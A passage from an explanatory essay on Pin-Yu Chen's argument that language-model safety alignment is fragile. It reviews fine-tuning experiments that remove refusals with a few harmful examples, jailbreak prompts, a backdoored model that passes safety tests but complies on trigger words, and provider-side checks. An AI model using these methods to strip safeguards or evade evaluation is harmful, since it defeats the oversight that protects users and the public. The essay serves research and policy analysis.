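# Pin-Yu Chen's position that the safety alignment of language models is shallow and fragile

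## What Chen claims and the background needed to follow it

Safety alignment is the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, such as for instructions on breaking into a house. Pin-Yu Chen, a computer scientist at IBM Research, has argued since 2023, mostly with co-authors, that this training is easy to undo. A short round of further training can remove the refusals, sometimes unintentionally, and a suitable prompt can bypass them. The argument matters most when outsiders can retrain a model, either because they can download it or because its developer sells retraining as a service.

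Chen received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2016 and is a principal research scientist and manager at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, according to the biography for his October 2026 webinar, *Computational Safety for Generative AI*. Before turning to language models, he studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. In *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI* (2025), a set of workshop slides, Chen shows a classifier that labels a picture "bagel" and then, after a small perturbation, "piano". He co-wrote a textbook on the subject, *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning*, and has contributed to IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. People in that field judge a system by its worst case rather than its average, and Chen judges language models the same way.

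### How a model gets its refusals

Chen (2025), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, divides the making of a language model into pre-training and alignment. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. For a text of $T$ tokens, training lowers the quantity

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. What comes out is a base model. It can continue almost any text, and a harmful question is one more text to continue.

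Alignment starts from the base model and trains it on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, some of which are refusals. Now training lowers

$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The result is an aligned model, which follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the aligned model gave no harmful answers.

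Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a task such as coding. It normally lowers the same quantity as alignment does, but uses the customer's pairs instead of the developer's. If a firm fine-tunes a model on legal summaries, training changes whichever weights make the summaries more probable. If the model's refusals also depended on some of those weights, the formula contains no penalty for losing them. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small added update to each chosen layer.

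Who can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and retrain it. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the adapted model without handing over its weights, so the customer controls much less. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they could change only one setting, the number of passes over the data. They also chose the data, and this was enough control to compromise the model's safety.

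A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. The prompt might ask the model to play a character without scruples, or include a string of odd-looking tokens that a search algorithm has found.

Researchers measure whether refusals have weakened by counting harmful answers. The 330 requests come from the 2023 paper, which has thirty for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers got a 5, the worst score. For attacks, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful is sometimes a guard model, a separate model that rates text as safe or unsafe, and sometimes a list of keywords.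 All of these judges, including GPT-4, make mistakes. Chen points out that a judge that looks for words like "Sorry" can miss a model that apologizes and then complies. Papers also use different judges and requests, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

### Fragile is one claim, shallow another

Alignment is "fragile" in its behavior if a small change to the model or the prompt makes the refusals disappear. Anyone with access can test this by making the change and counting the refusals. "Shallow" describes a mechanism, in which safety training changed so little inside the model that a small change is enough to undo it.

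If alignment is shallow, it is likely to be fragile, but the inference from fragility to shallowness is much weaker. Refusals might vanish after ten training examples because alignment had barely changed the model, or because fine-tuning can overwrite thorough changes as easily as slight ones.

Chen makes the fragility claim in his own name. In the abstract of a July 2025 invited talk, *There's No Free Lunch in Safety in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, he wrote that fine-tuning can cause "significant performance degradation in safety" even when the data contain no malicious intent. In a heading in the October 2025 slides, he described fine-tuning as "(accidentally)" weakening the guardrails. In an April 2025 talk, also called *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, he asked whether one can detect that an update "will break AI alignment". He does not call alignment shallow in any of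 these sources or in his sole-author paper.

The closest he comes is one sentence in the 2023 paper, on which he is the fourth of seven authors. Qi and colleagues had removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. They wrote that this suggests current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". That may well be a good guess about the mechanism, but the experiment only counted harmful answers before and after fine-tuning. It did not measure how much alignment had changed inside the model. When Chen presents the same results in his slides two years later, he puts them under the heading "LLMs are (too) Powerful Few-Shot Learners", meaning that they pick up new behavior from a handful of examples. That sounds more like a remark about how readily models learn than about how shallow their alignment is.

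The phrase "shallow safety alignment" comes from the 2024 paper on token depth. Its first author, Xiangyu Qi, also led the 2023 paper, and Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson worked on both. Chen is not among the 2024 paper's eight authors, and the version that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists the same eight. They call alignment shallow because it mainly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, so depth here refers to position in the answer. An alignment method could in principle alter many weights and still be shallow in this sense, so even a clear confirmation of the token-depth finding would not settle whether the changes to the model were "surface-level".

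The confusion between "shallow" and "fragile" is understandable. O'Regan's (2025) article for Princeton's computer science department, *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, quotes Mittal calling the safety mechanisms "very fragile" while describing the research on shallow alignment.

### Old attacks under new names

Chen tells audiences that nobody needs to build safety guardrails for generative AI from scratch, because much of the work already exists for older systems. A table in his October 2025 slides matches problems in those systems with problems in generative AI. Adversarial examples correspond to problematic prompts. Malicious instructions correspond to both data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in a training set, and backdoors, in which the planted examples teach the model to misbehave on a secret trigger. Out-of-distribution generalization, the ability to cope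 with inputs unlike the training data, corresponds to alignment, since a model should refuse a harmful request even if no request like it appeared in its safety training.

The comparison with image attacks works fairly well for prompts. In both cases an attacker searches for a version of the input that changes the output, and some of the search methods carry over almost directly. But the altered bagel picture has to look unchanged to a human, whereas a jailbreak can be several pages of invented dialogue that would fool no human reader. The bagel picture also has a correct label, while whether something is "harmful" is a matter of judgment.

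Qi and colleagues, Chen's co-authors, found in 2023 that training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakens refusals, though less severely. This case worries them most, and Chen's translation of data poisoning doesn't cover it because poisoning requires an attacker. The closest older idea is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Qi and colleagues mention forgetting as a possible cause, but Chen's table doesn't include it.

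### The safety question as a test between two hypotheses

In the sole-author paper, Chen proposes a common format for such problems. He defines computational safety as the set of safety problems that one can pose as a hypothesis test, a standard tool of signal processing. For example, a radar operator who receives a faint echo must decide whether an aircraft caused it (the alternative hypothesis, $H_1$) or it is only noise (the null hypothesis, $H_0$). The operator computes a number $s$ from the echo and chooses $H_1$ if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$.

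With generative AI, nobody can write the hypotheses down precisely in advance. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the context, which Chen said in April 2025 includes where the user is. So a judge function $J(x,y)$ takes the prompt and the answer and returns 1 or 0 as a stand-in for the truth. When the judge is itself an AI model, Chen calls this generative hypothesis testing.

For fine-tuning, $H_1$ is that the update compromises safety alignment and $H_0$ is that it is legitimate. Suppose a provider's aligned model has weights $\theta$, and training on a customer's data would change them by $\Delta\theta$. To compute $s$ before hosting the new model, with weights $\theta+\Delta\theta$, the provider could put a few hundred harmful requests to both models, have a judge score the answers, and take the rise in the harmfulness rate. With $\eta$ at five percentage points, a rise from 0% to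 2% passes and a rise from 0% to 16% does not. A false positive rejects a harmless update and annoys a customer, while a false negative passes a compromised model, which someone may use for fraud. Raising $\eta$ reduces false positives but increases false negatives. $s$ can also be computed from the weights instead of the answers, as in Safe LoRA, a defense Chen helped develop.

Chen describes hypothesis testing as a choice among mutually exclusive hypotheses, but on an ordinary reading these two are not exclusive. A school that fine-tunes a tutoring model on harmless exercises has made a legitimate update, yet by Chen's account it may have weakened the model's refusals. The test only makes sense if "legitimate" means "leaves the refusals intact". The slides come closer to this meaning elsewhere, where they contrast a harmful model update with a benign one. Even then, somebody has to choose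 the threshold $\eta$, because refusals weaken by degrees and the framework doesn't give a figure for how much weakening counts as compromise.

A judge also evaluates only the answers to requests that testers try. The 2023 team deliberately trained a model to produce a false negative. It refused most harmful requests in the usual test but answered most of them when three particular nonsense words were added after the request.

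The framework can still help organize detection, but it offers no separate evidence that alignment is fragile. Chen works through jailbreak prompts and AI-generated content at length, but covers fine-tuning only in a table row and short accounts of two team projects.

### Who wrote what

Chen's publication list has 72 journal and magazine articles and 275 conference and workshop papers. He has so many publications that his name on a paper is weak evidence that he would choose every phrase in it, so it matters which source a statement comes from.

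In his sole-author paper, slides and talks, where he speaks for himself, Chen treats fragility as a serious fault that engineers can largely repair. He makes the fairly measured claims that fine-tuning can weaken safety, by accident or by design, and that there is "no free lunch". In the slides, he presents dynamic safety shaping, a method from *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), and concludes that it "almost solves" the safety problem in fine-tuning, though it requires running an additional guard model.

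*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) is a theory paper by Chen, Shen and colleagues. Chen is its first and corresponding author, and he and Han Shen contributed equally. The paper's wording is stronger. According to the abstract, researchers have observed that gaining capability through fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety". Observations can show that safety fell in the cases people tried, but they can't quite show that the loss is inevitable.

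The team papers contain most of the experiments but are the least reliable guide to Chen's own phrasing. Besides the 2023 paper, they include Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, where Chen is sixth of seven authors, and Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, where he is second of nine. Peng and colleagues describe "brittleness" in models that reason step by step before answering, which extends the fragility claim to a newer kind of model. Chen clearly stands behind the 2023 findings, since he repeats them in his own slides, but the slides do not include the sentence about surface-level changes.

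## Fine-tuning experiments and what their authors concluded about open and closed models

The argument that alignment is fragile rests largely on experiments that Qi and colleagues, including Chen, ran in 2023. They fine-tuned two models on several datasets and compared each model's harmfulness rate before and after. One was the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and the other was the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, the aligned version of Llama-2-7B.

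### Ten harmful examples

In the most hostile test, the training data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Fine-tuning on ten such pairs raised the share of the 330 test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20, and the Llama-2 run took only five gradient steps, or updates to the model's weights. The team estimated that developers use thousands or millions of examples to train models to refuse harmful requests.

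The ten training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not just memorized specific answers. They still performed well on ordinary tasks, so the training had not simply broken them. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful examples made little difference, while Llama-2 needed about 50 before its rate of harmful responses levelled off near 80%.

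Harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning in the experiments by Qi and colleagues:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
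| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

### Harmless data

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of general instructions with suitable answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for questions about images. Developers use all three to make models more helpful. One pass of training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from about 18 requests to about 105. Llama-2's rose from one request to about 53. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The team used the same prompt for each dataset before and after training, so it can't explain the rise.

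The people affected have no reason to expect this damage. The fine-tuned models complied more consistently with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, so a customer who spot-checks a model with a few requests about violence could easily miss the problem. Training settings more aggressive than the official guidelines generally made the loss of safety worse, so customers can limit it somewhat by following the guidelines.

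The obvious remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. When the team added 100 refusal examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This was a large improvement, but the model still gave about 76 harmful answers, compared with 6 from the original model. With the Alpaca dataset, 250 refusal examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did not lower it further. A provider can add refusals to every customer's data, even if the customer objects, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out.

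The team also found that data screening, like later safety tests, can miss a compromised model.

### What the counts leave out

GPT-4 alone produced the main scores. The team compared its judgments with those of human raters and other detection tools, but later researchers have become warier of relying on one judge. *DataShield* (2026), a study of risky fine-tuning data, repeated its scoring with a second judge model because judges can differ substantially. It also counted answers scored 4 as unsafe, whereas the harmfulness rate counts only 5s, so by that standard the 2023 rates might be too low.

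Chance also affects the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained the same model on the same data several times and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other chance details. In the most extreme case, one run produced a model that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. Two experiments can therefore differ by nine points through chance alone, so the difference between 87.0% and 88.8% is not worth interpreting. A rise from 1.8% to 88.8% is far too big to explain this way.

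The most important limitation is that a harmful answer may not lead to actual harm. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how realistic or serious the harms would be. An answer can comply with a request and still be useless to a criminal. Similarly, as Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model further, it fulfilled more of the harmful requests, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed much less. In a Mistral model, average and maximum toxicity both rose. The experiments therefore show that refusals disappear, but the resulting danger depends on what information the model can provide and who is asking.

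### Newer models

There is little sign that developers have fixed the problem in open-weight models released since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five runs for each combination. Using a different set of 440 harmful requests and a different judge, they found a substantial increase in harmful answers in every case. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated the test with ten harmful examples on other models, using LoRA. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, ended with attack success rates above 70% on three sets of harmful requests. The larger Qwen-14B lost its refusals in much the same way, so size alone did not protect it.

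Those are all fairly small models. A second-hand report describes a test on a much larger one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-drafted news digest, a tester cut that model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core capabilities. The work took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, which is much more than 20 cents but would not deter anyone with a serious purpose.

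The evidence on closed models is mixed. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that the strongest closed models available for fine-tuning were still vulnerable despite their providers' moderation, and that several newer ones seemed more vulnerable. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe, but when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on such data through OpenAI's service, it became safer on average. They warn that this result is hard to compare with their others, because OpenAI controls the training and discloses little about it. GPT-4o mini may be more robust, or OpenAI may have added something to the process.

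### From the experiments to policy

In January 2024, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief by the same seven people, including Chen (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if customers can fine-tune a closed model, its risks come close to those of an open one. This challenged a common way of thinking about regulation, which treats open models as dangerous and closed models as under control. They therefore wanted policymakers to worry less about how a company releases a model and more about how people use it afterwards.

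They also wanted providers to warn customers, such as the makers of a school app, that the original refusals may not survive fine-tuning. A warning is easy to give and hard to object to, but it might mostly shift responsibility to the app's makers, who are probably worse at testing for safety than the company that built the model. Customers could repeat the safety training after their own fine-tuning if companies shared their safety measures. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies kept these measures private even when they released the model, and urged governments to encourage sharing. They also asked for guidelines and safe harbors, which would legally protect researchers who test models responsibly.

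Qi and colleagues had already raised the question of liability in the 2023 paper. They thought it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time if a customer's fine-tuning removed a model's trained refusals and the finished product hurt someone. The fine-tuning might also break the causal link to the original developer, at least if the model could not have done the harm without the fine-tuning. They concluded that an education company that fine-tunes a model must invest as much in safety as the original developer did, which seems demanding for a small firm.

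For open-weight models, the team suggested adding technical requirements to licenses. A license could require anyone who releases a fine-tuned version to pass the developer's safety checks first, or to include refusals in the training data. This could work quite well for careless users, but it does little about malicious ones, who can ignore a license in private. The team conceded that enforcement against adversaries is difficult. They also pointed out a problem with proposals to license models based on a pre-deployment test, which is that customers may change the model after it has been tested.

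### Are closed models really as risky?

The brief contains weaker and stronger versions of its main claim. In some places, Henderson and colleagues write that fine-tuning brings closed models "closer" to open ones. Elsewhere they write that removing the guardrails is "just as easy and affordable" for closed models, and that customization results in "the same risks".

The claim that safety training was as easy to remove from closed models as from open ones was fair in 2023. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals than Llama-2's, and the team's data did not trigger OpenAI's moderation. But the risk is not equal, because a closed model's provider sees the training data, hosts the finished model and can switch it off. The brief's authors partly recognize this, saying that closed models may be better suited to future defenses, though with some loss of customer privacy.

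Some of those defenses now exist. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company screens data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, an automated tester holds simulated conversations with the new model, and Microsoft refuses to deploy it if the share of harmful answers is too high. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test in 13 categories, including illicit advice and harassment, with a pass mark for each. The company blocks models that fail, but it still tells customers to run their own tests. It accepts datasets with as few as ten examples, the number that the 2023 team needed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company can also cut off individual users whom its monitoring catches breaking the rules.

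These checks are close to Chen's hypothesis test, and they produce the errors one would expect. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a Microsoft customer reports that the data screen stopped a training job because of violent content, which the customer needed to build a classifier. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model failed the safety tests although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. These are only individual complaints, but they show why a provider can't simply make its thresholds as strict as possible.

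A provider can also stop selling fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027. It has given no safety reason. Fine-tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires their base model, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By contrast, anyone who fine-tuned a Llama-2 model in 2023 and kept the file can still run it.

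Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Microsoft plans to keep hosting fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 for approved customers. This method trains a model by scoring its answers. The software company Tessl reports that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini and that Amazon's Bedrock service offers it for Claude.

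The parity claim seems right about the weakness of the refusals but wrong, or at least out of date, about the overall risk. A closed model's provider has imperfect checks, but it gets several chances to catch a bad model and can withdraw one that gets through. A compromised closed model could still be more dangerous than an open one if it is more capable. The advice to look at downstream use works better for accidents than for attacks. A tutoring app with weakened refusals is equally hazardous to a pupil whether its makers started from Llama or GPT. But when someone removes the refusals on purpose, it matters a great deal whether a company can still block or withdraw the model.

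### Removing knowledge before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer's last real chance to limit misuse of an open-weight model comes before release. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used that chance in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says the cuts covered both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks in its reinforcement learning.

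Moonshot had some reason not to rely on refusals. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on its previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Unlike refusal training, filtering the training data tries to keep the model from learning the skill at all. Qi, Henderson and their co-authors had listed such filtering as a possible remedy in both the 2023 paper and the brief, but they did not expect it to be a complete one, because a model can work out harmful things from harmless material.

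Moonshot's own figures support this. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained without the filtering solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The filtering removed 9.5 percentage points from a 57-point improvement, so the public still got a far better hacking tool than it had before.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the unfiltered version would have set a new high, while the released one did not. Constantin notes that these are Moonshot's own numbers. The scores are also for the model as released, before anyone had trained it further on hacking material. Restoring a missing skill probably takes more data and effort than removing a refusal, but a model that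 already solves 81% of the tasks has most of the skill left.

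## Measurements and theory of why safety is lost

The 2023 experiments could not show why the refusals disappeared. Chen has since co-written three papers to look for an explanation. They cover how far a model's weights can change before the model stops refusing, which fine-tuning data do the most damage, and whether a model can learn a new task without losing any safety.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed the weights of four aligned models at random and looked for the point where refusals stopped. For each layer $i$, with weights $\theta_i$, they drew a random direction $d_i$ and scaled it to the size of the layer. They then moved the whole model along that direction by an amount $\alpha$ and measured its safety $S$:

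$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|,\qquad f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\hat d).$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the change to each layer is a tenth the size of the layer. $S$ was the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set. An attack counted as successful if the answer lacked a refusal phrase.

In versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for some distance as $\alpha$ moved away from zero, then rose abruptly, almost like a step. Scores on knowledge tests changed much more gradually. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a "safety basin". If refusals depended on a delicate setting of the weights, they should have started to fade as soon as $\alpha$ left zero. The basin also appeared when a guard model judged the responses and when the team used the 2023 paper's requests, and it was wider in a 13-billion-parameter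 Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one.

Sample answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat show what happens at the edge. The unaltered model solved a simple sum and refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At $\alpha=-0.25$ it still solved the sum but began writing the tutorial. At $\alpha=\pm0.5$ it produced gibberish for both prompts. An attacker would therefore want the model in the zone where it has lost its refusals but is still competent.

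The basin is evidence of local robustness as well as fragility, but the robustness is to random changes in the weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction most improves the model's fit to the training data, and Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly at right angles to that path. A model could therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still lose its refusals after a few steps of fine-tuning.

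The team also traced Llama-2-7b-Chat's path as they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. They drew a line from the aligned model to the final one and marked the model's position after each of the five passes over the data. Each pass took the model further from its starting point, until it was outside the basin. This picture is useful but doesn't explain much, because a line drawn to end at a model they already knew was unsafe had to leave the basin somewhere. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

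Jailbreaks can be fragile too. Small random changes to a model's weights stopped some jailbreak prompts from working, although the team had only four prompts that had jailbroken Llama-2 beforehand.

### The VISAGE score and the system prompt

Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a score called VISAGE, which is supposed to predict how badly fine-tuning will damage a model. It is the average safety margin over random perturbations:

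$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\big],\quad \text{counting only points where } S(\alpha)<S_{\max}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is 100, the highest possible attack success rate, so a higher score means a safer model. The team averaged the score over three random directions.

The final condition drops every point where all attacks succeed, so the score measures the depth of the basin and largely ignores its width. A model that refuses everything within a narrow range and nothing outside it would score 100, the same as a model that refuses everything throughout. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work, but width seems at least as relevant to whether fine-tuning will push a model out of the basin.

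The team tested the prediction on two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat, which scored 85.32, and Vicuna-7B v1.5, which scored 73.26. After the models were trained on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 89.2% on Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The higher-scoring model resisted attacks better, as predicted, but only slightly, and with two models the prediction had an even chance of being right by luck. The paper also gives the same Vicuna model a score of 77.37 elsewhere, so a difference of a few points is probably meaningless.

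The system prompt had a larger effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 scored 74.11 with its default prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, and 20.78 without it, so much of that model's safety came from the prompt rather than the weights. Telling models to be an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" generally reduced safety less than giving them no prompt. Peng and colleagues write that Llama-2's default prompt improves safety "universally", but in their own results it lowered Mistral v0.2's score from 82.04 to 73.69 and Vicuna v1.3's slightly.

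### Fine-tuning data that resemble the safety data

VISAGE does not account for the data a customer fine-tunes on. Hsiung and colleagues suspected that this data matters a great deal, and that guardrails weaken most when it resembles the data used to build them.

Their suspicion came from an experiment in which they sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Unexpectedly, this damaged the model's safety 15.7% more than training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data.

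Developers rarely publish their alignment data, so the team had to build aligned models of their own. They trained Llama-2-7B's base model on 52,000 general conversations, mixed with safety data that paired up to 7,774 harmful prompts with Llama-2-7b-Chat's responses. To measure similarity, they ran every example through a chat model that had no safety training and took its internal state at the last token of the answer. This state is a long vector of numbers. The similarity of a safety example $u$ and a task example $v$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

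$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way. The team averaged each safety example's similarity to all the task examples, ranked the safety examples, and aligned separate models on the most similar, the least similar and a random selection. Then they fine-tuned each model on the task. The harmfulness score below is the share of answers that a moderation model called unsafe, so it is not comparable with the 2023 harmfulness rates.

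Harmfulness scores of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning, by the safety data used to align it:

| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list requests | 74.33% | 72.67% | 71.67% | 69.67% |
| 100 harmful pairs | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% | 64.00% |
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% | 32.33% |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% | 29.67% |

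The headline result is that low similarity cuts the harmfulness score by up to 10.33 percentage points. One test on Gemma-2-2B shows a larger gap of 20 points, but the typical gap for Llama-2-7B is much smaller than either. Most of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Fraser and colleagues found that repeated runs differed by up to nine points when only the random seed changed, which is good reason to distrust any single gap.

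The direction of the effect is better supported. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-13B and two Gemma-2 models, with subsets of 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Without added defenses, the least similar subset gave a lower score than the most similar one in 31 of 32 comparisons. Some of the larger models aligned on the least similar data were already safer before fine-tuning, which accounts for part of the difference. The Llama-2-7B models, however, were almost equally safe at the start. The 5,000-example subsets share at least 2,226 examples because the full set has only 7,774, and this overlap probably hides some of the effect.

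The last column suggests that the number of examples matters more than their similarity. The full set protected Llama-2-7B better on every task than the 5,000 least similar examples did, even though it includes all the examples thought to be risky. A developer who discarded similar data to make the guardrails more durable would probably weaken them overall.

Hsiung and colleagues also conclude that developers should keep alignment data private so that attackers can't imitate it. This is in some tension with the 2024 policy brief, in which Chen and his co-authors urged companies to share their safety measures.

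### Two strategies as optimization problems

The theory paper by Chen, Shen and others gives another reason to share the original safety data. Chen and colleagues analyze two strategies for a customer who wants to fine-tune a model without losing its safety, and who may not have that data.

In the first, the customer trains on substitute safety data, which the paper calls proxy data, alongside the task. Let $\ell_f(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the task data, and $\hat\ell(\theta)$ the same average over the proxy data. The problem is

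$$\min_\theta\ \ell_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\ell(\theta)\le\epsilon_1 .$$

In practice the customer minimizes $\ell_f(\theta)+\lambda\hat\ell(\theta)$, where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on safety.

The second strategy needs no safety data. The customer simply keeps the new weights close to the aligned weights $\theta_s$:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta-\theta_s\|\le\epsilon_2 .$$

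The paper measures the result by two gaps. The safety gap $G_s$ is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest achievable loss, and the capability gap $G_f$ is the same thing for the task. For the first strategy, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$G_s=\mathcal O\!\left(\tfrac1\lambda\right)+\mathcal O\big(\|\hat{\mathcal D}-\mathcal D_s\|_{TV}\big)+\text{(terms for differences in the answers)},$$

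$$G_f\le\lambda\sum_{x\text{ in both}}\hat{\mathcal D}(x)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

$\mathcal D_s$ and $\hat{\mathcal D}$ are the distributions of prompts in the original and proxy safety data. Under the first bound, safety is better preserved when $\lambda$ is large and the proxy data resemble the original. In the second bound, $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the answers to prompt $x$ in the proxy data and the task data, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much they differ. Only prompts that occur in both datasets count. For example, if the safety data pair a question about picking locks with a refusal, and a locksmith's training data pair the same question with instructions, the model can't match both.

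These results assume that the model can reproduce the desired answers exactly and that $\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ has an upper limit. The second assumption is always true because a probability can't exceed 1, but the proof needs a lower limit, so that no answer has a probability close to zero. Real models give almost every long answer a tiny probability, so the constants hidden in the $\mathcal O$ terms could be enormous.

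For the second strategy, the bounds are

$$G_s(\theta)\le L_s\,\epsilon_2+G_s(\theta_s),\qquad G_f(\theta)\le G_f(\theta_s)-\frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'_f}.$$

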